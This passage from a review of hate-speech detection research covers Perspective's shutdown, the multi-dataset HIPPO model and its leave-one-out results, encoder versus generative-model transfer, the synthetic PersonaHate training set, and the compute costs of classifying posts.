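Perspective, the best detector in most of these tests, is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the service's last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and will not help users move to another service. It says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

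Researchers will then be unable to repeat the Perspective results in HateCheck, *Latent Hatred* or HateDay. Comparing those results was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers rescored a public collection of prompts with a later version, and about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic while 232 changed the other way. Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can still compare new detectors with Perspective on those texts, but not on new posts.

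## HIPPO: a generative language model trained on 36 datasets

Most of the detectors in the HateDay tests were encoders, each trained on one dataset or a few. In August 2026, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser's *From Specialization to Generalization* presented HIPPO, a single generative language model trained on 36 English datasets, each with its own labels. It scored slightly higher than separate models trained for each dataset, but the average score was 14 points lower when the researchers left a dataset out of training.

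### How a generative model classifies a post

A fine-tuned encoder has a fixed set of labels, and its last layer has one row of weights for each. The classifier is trained on each label only through the posts that carry it. To add a label, a developer has to add a row and train the model again.

A generative model continues a text. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one and repeats the process. To classify a post, the developer puts the post and a question into the prompt, and the model writes the answer. For a yes-or-no task, HIPPO's prompt introduces the model as an expert on hate speech, quotes the post and asks whether it belongs to a category such as "hateful". If researchers need a score for ranking posts, they can compare the probabilities of the two answers:

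score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

With a probability of 0.6 for "yes", 0.2 for "no" and 0.2 for all other tokens together, the score is 0.75.

The label is now part of the input, and the prompt can also include its definition. A generative model can therefore give the same post two different labels when each is correct under a different definition. It computes f(x, d) for a post x and a definition d, while an encoder computes only f(x).

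Models do not always follow the definition, though. In Wang and Song's tests, models kept missing hate against women. Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt also made one of the four models miss more hate against immigrants, a group the definition does not mention.

### Turning 36 datasets into questions

Edman, Dementieva and Fraser rewrote 649,761 training examples as questions and answers covering 61 tasks. The sources include the datasets of Davidson, Waseem and Hovy, and Founta, as well as HatEval and Stormfront. Where a dataset has several levels of labels, the questions form a short dialogue. For example, if the answer to "hateful?" is yes, the next question is what kind of hate the post contains. The model answers with a letter, which worked much better than writing out the category's name. In some tasks it writes text instead, such as a polite version of a toxic comment.

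The researchers removed about 25,000 duplicates. Only 75 posts appeared in more than one dataset with conflicting labels, and the researchers kept the "hateful or offensive" label for these. They could not filter out the more common conflict, in which two datasets label similar but not identical posts differently.

HIPPO's prompts name the labels without defining them. The guidelines of many datasets were unavailable, and if a definition always appeared with posts from the same dataset, the model could have learned to use it to identify that dataset. The researchers suggest paraphrasing the definitions in future work.

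They started from Qwen3, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weight matrices W fixed and learns a small correction to them:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, then B is 1,000 by 32 and A is 32 by 1,000, so training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of a million. Training took about a day on one graphics processor.

### Results on 17 tasks

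The researchers tested HIPPO on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. They compared it with copies of Qwen3 trained on one dataset each, the best published system for each task, and GPT5-mini, a small commercial model that received only a prompt. Most scores are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Average over | HIPPO | Separate models | Best published | GPT5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 tasks | 70.3 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 55.3 |
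| Five main yes-or-no tasks | 78.2 | 77.0 | 80.3 | 74.6 |
| The other 12 tasks | 67.0 | 64.3 | 63.6 | 47.2 |

The separate models are the best test of whether combining datasets helps, because they share HIPPO's architecture and pretraining. HIPPO beat them on 14 of the 17 tasks and scored 2.3 points higher on average across all 17. The gain suggests that generative models, like the encoders of Antypas and Camacho-Collados, can learn from many datasets at once.

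HIPPO's lead over the best published systems is less convincing. It lost to them on ten of the 17 tasks, and its higher average depends on three tasks where it leads by 18 to 31 points. On the other 14, HIPPO averages 68.6 and the published systems 71.3. The separate models also beat the published scores on the three tasks, by 16 to 21 points, so combining datasets cannot be the main reason for HIPPO's lead there. The published systems may have used different scoring rules.

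GPT5-mini was only 3.6 points behind HIPPO on the five tasks of deciding whether a post is hateful, offensive or misogynous. It fell far behind on tasks with finer categories or special answer formats, which its prompts named but did not explain.

HIPPO fell furthest behind the best published system on HatEval's main task, where it scored 56.8 and that system, a generative model with 20 billion parameters, scored 70.8. HIPPO also did worse than the support vector machine that won the 2019 competition (65.1), GPT5-mini (66.8) and even Qwen3 before any fine-tuning (58.1). Because HatEval's test tweets differ from its training tweets, a model that learns the patterns in the training tweets can do worse on the test than one that never saw them.

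Model size mattered mostly at the lower end. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 71.7, only 1.4 points more than HIPPO. One with 0.6 billion averaged 29.4, partly because it often answered neither "yes" nor "no".

### Leaving one dataset out

All of HIPPO's scores above come from in-dataset testing, because its training included posts from every test dataset. For a cross-dataset test, the researchers trained nine more models, each without one of the nine test datasets, and tested each on the dataset left out of its training. The earlier work on combined encoder training did not include this stricter test.

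| Average over | No training | Target dataset left out | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |
| 11 tasks with a counterpart in another dataset | 56.0 | 63.7 | 70.2 |
| 6 tasks without a full counterpart | 40.0 | 43.2 | 70.3 |

Training on other datasets raised the average by 6 points, and adding the target dataset raised it by another 14. Less than a third of the total gain therefore carried over to a dataset the model had not seen.

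The six tasks without a full counterpart account for more than two thirds of the 14-point difference. Several of them use categories specific to one dataset, such as "derogation" and "animosity" in a dataset about sexism. Someone who knows only these two names cannot tell where the annotators drew the line between them. A model can learn the distinction from the dataset's own examples, but it is of little use on other datasets.

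The clearest case is HatEval's second task, which includes deciding whether a hateful tweet has a specific target. In HatEval, only individuals count as targets, while other datasets also include groups. The untrained model scored 33.3, the model trained without HatEval scored only 29.3, and HIPPO scored 80.0. Most of the 51-point difference between the last two probably comes from learning how HatEval uses its labels. Defining "target" in the prompt might have recovered some of it, but the researchers did not test this.

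On the 11 tasks with counterparts, the model still lost 6.6 points without the target dataset, so unfamiliar labels do not explain the whole loss. The 6.6-point loss combines the effects of subtler differences in labelling and of differences in topics, search terms and authors, which the experiment does not separate.

Some of the scores on left-out datasets may be too high. On the main task of AMI18, a 2018 dataset on misogyny, the model trained without AMI18 scored 78.4, more than the model trained on AMI18 alone (74.8). Some AMI18 tweets were probably still in the training data through HatEval, which reused tweets from earlier misogyny competitions. The researchers removed duplicates within the training set, but this does not remove copies of test posts.

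Training on data from other languages can also hurt a model's performance. HIPPO's full English training lowered its classification scores in other languages, while a version trained on only 1,000 examples per dataset did better. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) compared a model trained on 14 languages with models trained on one language each. With the joint model, seven languages gained 2.9 points on average and the other seven lost 9.7. Merging only languages that had transferred well to each other caused no losses. The data for each language also differed in source and labels, so language was not the only difference.

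### Generative models with a classification layer

HIPPO's results don't show whether generative models transfer better than encoders, because the researchers trained no encoder on the same data. The xList-Hate study compares the two more directly. Besides testing their checklist, Girón and colleagues fine-tuned four encoders and eight generative models on one dataset at a time and tested them on others. The table gives AUC for one encoder and two generative models on the training dataset, then averaged over four others.

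| Training dataset | RoBERTa: same, others | Llama 3.2, 1 billion: same, others | Gemma 3, 12 billion: same, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.872, 0.738 | 0.894, 0.851 | 0.914, 0.896 |
| HateXplain | 0.873, 0.709 | 0.911, 0.788 | 0.928, 0.861 |
| Stormfront | 0.890, 0.751 | 0.927, 0.789 | 0.937, 0.872 |

Gemma's average lead over RoBERTa was 0.05 on the training datasets and 0.14 on unfamiliar ones, whereas BERTweet's lead over a support vector machine had hardly changed on unfamiliar data. Part of the increase in Gemma's lead comes from HateCheck, one of the four unfamiliar datasets in each test, on which the encoders did poorly. Without HateCheck, Gemma's lead on unfamiliar data is about 0.09, still nearly twice its lead on the training datasets.

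In this experiment, Girón and colleagues gave the generative models a classification layer, as they did with the encoders, so the models did not generate their answers. The better transfer must therefore come from the models themselves, which are larger and were trained on more text, and not from naming the label in the prompt. The experiment does not separate the effect of size from that of pretraining.

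Two models were exceptions. After training on HateXplain, Mistral, with 24 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.924 on that dataset but only 0.658 on the others, below BERT's 0.688. DeBERTa had an AUC of 0.149 on HateXplain's test posts, so it usually ranked harmless posts above hateful ones. Something evidently went wrong in that run, so the result doesn't count against encoders.

Training on another team's labels also beat prompting. Gemma's average AUC on the four datasets other than Measuring Hate Speech rose from 0.791 without training to 0.896 after training on Measuring Hate Speech. HIPPO's leave-one-out test supports the same conclusion.

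### PersonaHate: broader training data for both kinds of model

Better training data may let small encoders catch up. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic training set of 67,452 posts about 34 groups, half of them hateful. Eight language models wrote the posts, and six automatic judges labelled them by vote. The researchers trained encoders and generative models on this set and tested them on four other datasets. Language models also wrote the posts in one of the four, so the table gives a separate average for the three written by people.

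| Model | Training | F1, four datasets | F1, three human-written datasets | Posts per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | PersonaHate | 73.4 | 68.9 | 3,200 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | PersonaHate | 77.5 | 73.7 | 520 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | PersonaHate | 78.4 | 75.9 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Prompt only | 81.1 | 78.4 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompt only | 80.8 | 78.5 | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt only | 78.6 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
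| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt only | 73.1 | 68.5 | 1.5 |

DeBERTa-v3, with 184 million parameters, scored within a point of a Llama model more than 40 times its size, and within about 2 points on the human-written posts. The encoders in the xList-Hate study were much further behind. PersonaHate's broad coverage of groups and writing styles is a plausible reason for the smaller gap. When trained on 10,000 posts about the same five groups, DeBERTa-v3 had an F1 of 72.4 if the posts came from one language model and 76.4 if they came from eight. The two studies also used different measures and encoders, so their gaps are not strictly comparable.

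These scores are higher than they would be on ordinary posts, because Zhang and colleagues removed posts labelled offensive from the test data. They kept only 5,593 of Davidson's tweets, exactly the combined number of hateful tweets and tweets that are neither hateful nor offensive. The classifiers were therefore not tested on separating hate from other offensive language, the distinction that caused most of the errors in Davidson's study and many in HateDay.

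In another experiment, the researchers used only 540 synthetic examples to adapt three models to six recent topics, including masks, vaccines and the storming of the US Capitol. Llama's F1 rose from 61.0 to 76.7, and that of a RoBERTa model already trained on hate speech rose from 61.1 to 72.7. Claude Opus 4.6, given only a prompt, scored 58.8. Its errors may be partly due to how hate speech was defined. The prompt given to the language models that labelled PersonaHate lists race, religion, gender and similar characteristics, but not age or opinions about masks. If Claude's prompt contained a similar definition, Claude could apply it correctly and still miss posts labelled hateful in the test set.

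### Prompting newer models

GPT5-mini was a small model from 2025, so its score of 55.3 is poor evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do on HIPPO's tasks. The researchers also call their prompts unoptimised. They could not find a prompt with worked examples that did better than one without.

However, newer or larger models have not consistently agreed better with human labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost 8 points lower than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in the PersonaHate tests, mainly because its F1 on Measuring Hate Speech was only 48.0. GPT-6 Sol matched human labels far less well on ordinary comments than on HateCheck. A very capable model can still disagree with a dataset's annotators about what counts as hate speech, and fine-tuning brings its judgements closer to theirs. This is probably one reason fine-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters beat a prompted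 GPT-4o in all 14 languages that Bokaei and colleagues tested. That comparison favours fine-tuning, since each fine-tuned model was trained on posts from the same dataset it was tested on.

### The cost of reading every post

Ren and colleagues argue for small encoders because they are cheaper. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) supports this with figures for sorting news articles by topic. A million requests cost $6 to $10 with fine-tuned encoders and $276 to $1,272 with prompted language models, and the encoders were more accurate. Hate speech is harder to define than news topics, so the accuracy result may not carry over to it, but the difference in cost should.

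The speeds that Zhang and colleagues measured give a rough estimate of the computing power needed to score every English tweet. HateDay's figures imply about 51 million English tweets a day, or 590 a second. One graphics processor could score a day's tweets in under four and a half hours with BERT, or about 27 hours with DeBERTa-v3. The fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters would need about 20 processors to keep up with new tweets. It ran more slowly than a prompted model four times its size, so better software could probably reduce the number of processors needed.

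The researchers' cost estimates cover about 70,000 test posts. At the same rates, scoring all English tweets would cost around $80,000 a day with Claude Opus 4.6 but less than $400 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also more accurate in these tests. Price alone is therefore a strong argument against using the most expensive models, though not the cheapest.

Platforms can also use large models to label training data instead of every incoming post. DeBERTa-v3 was trained on posts that language models had written and labelled. On the four test datasets, it came within about a point of Claude Opus 4.6 and classified nearly 100 times as many posts per second.
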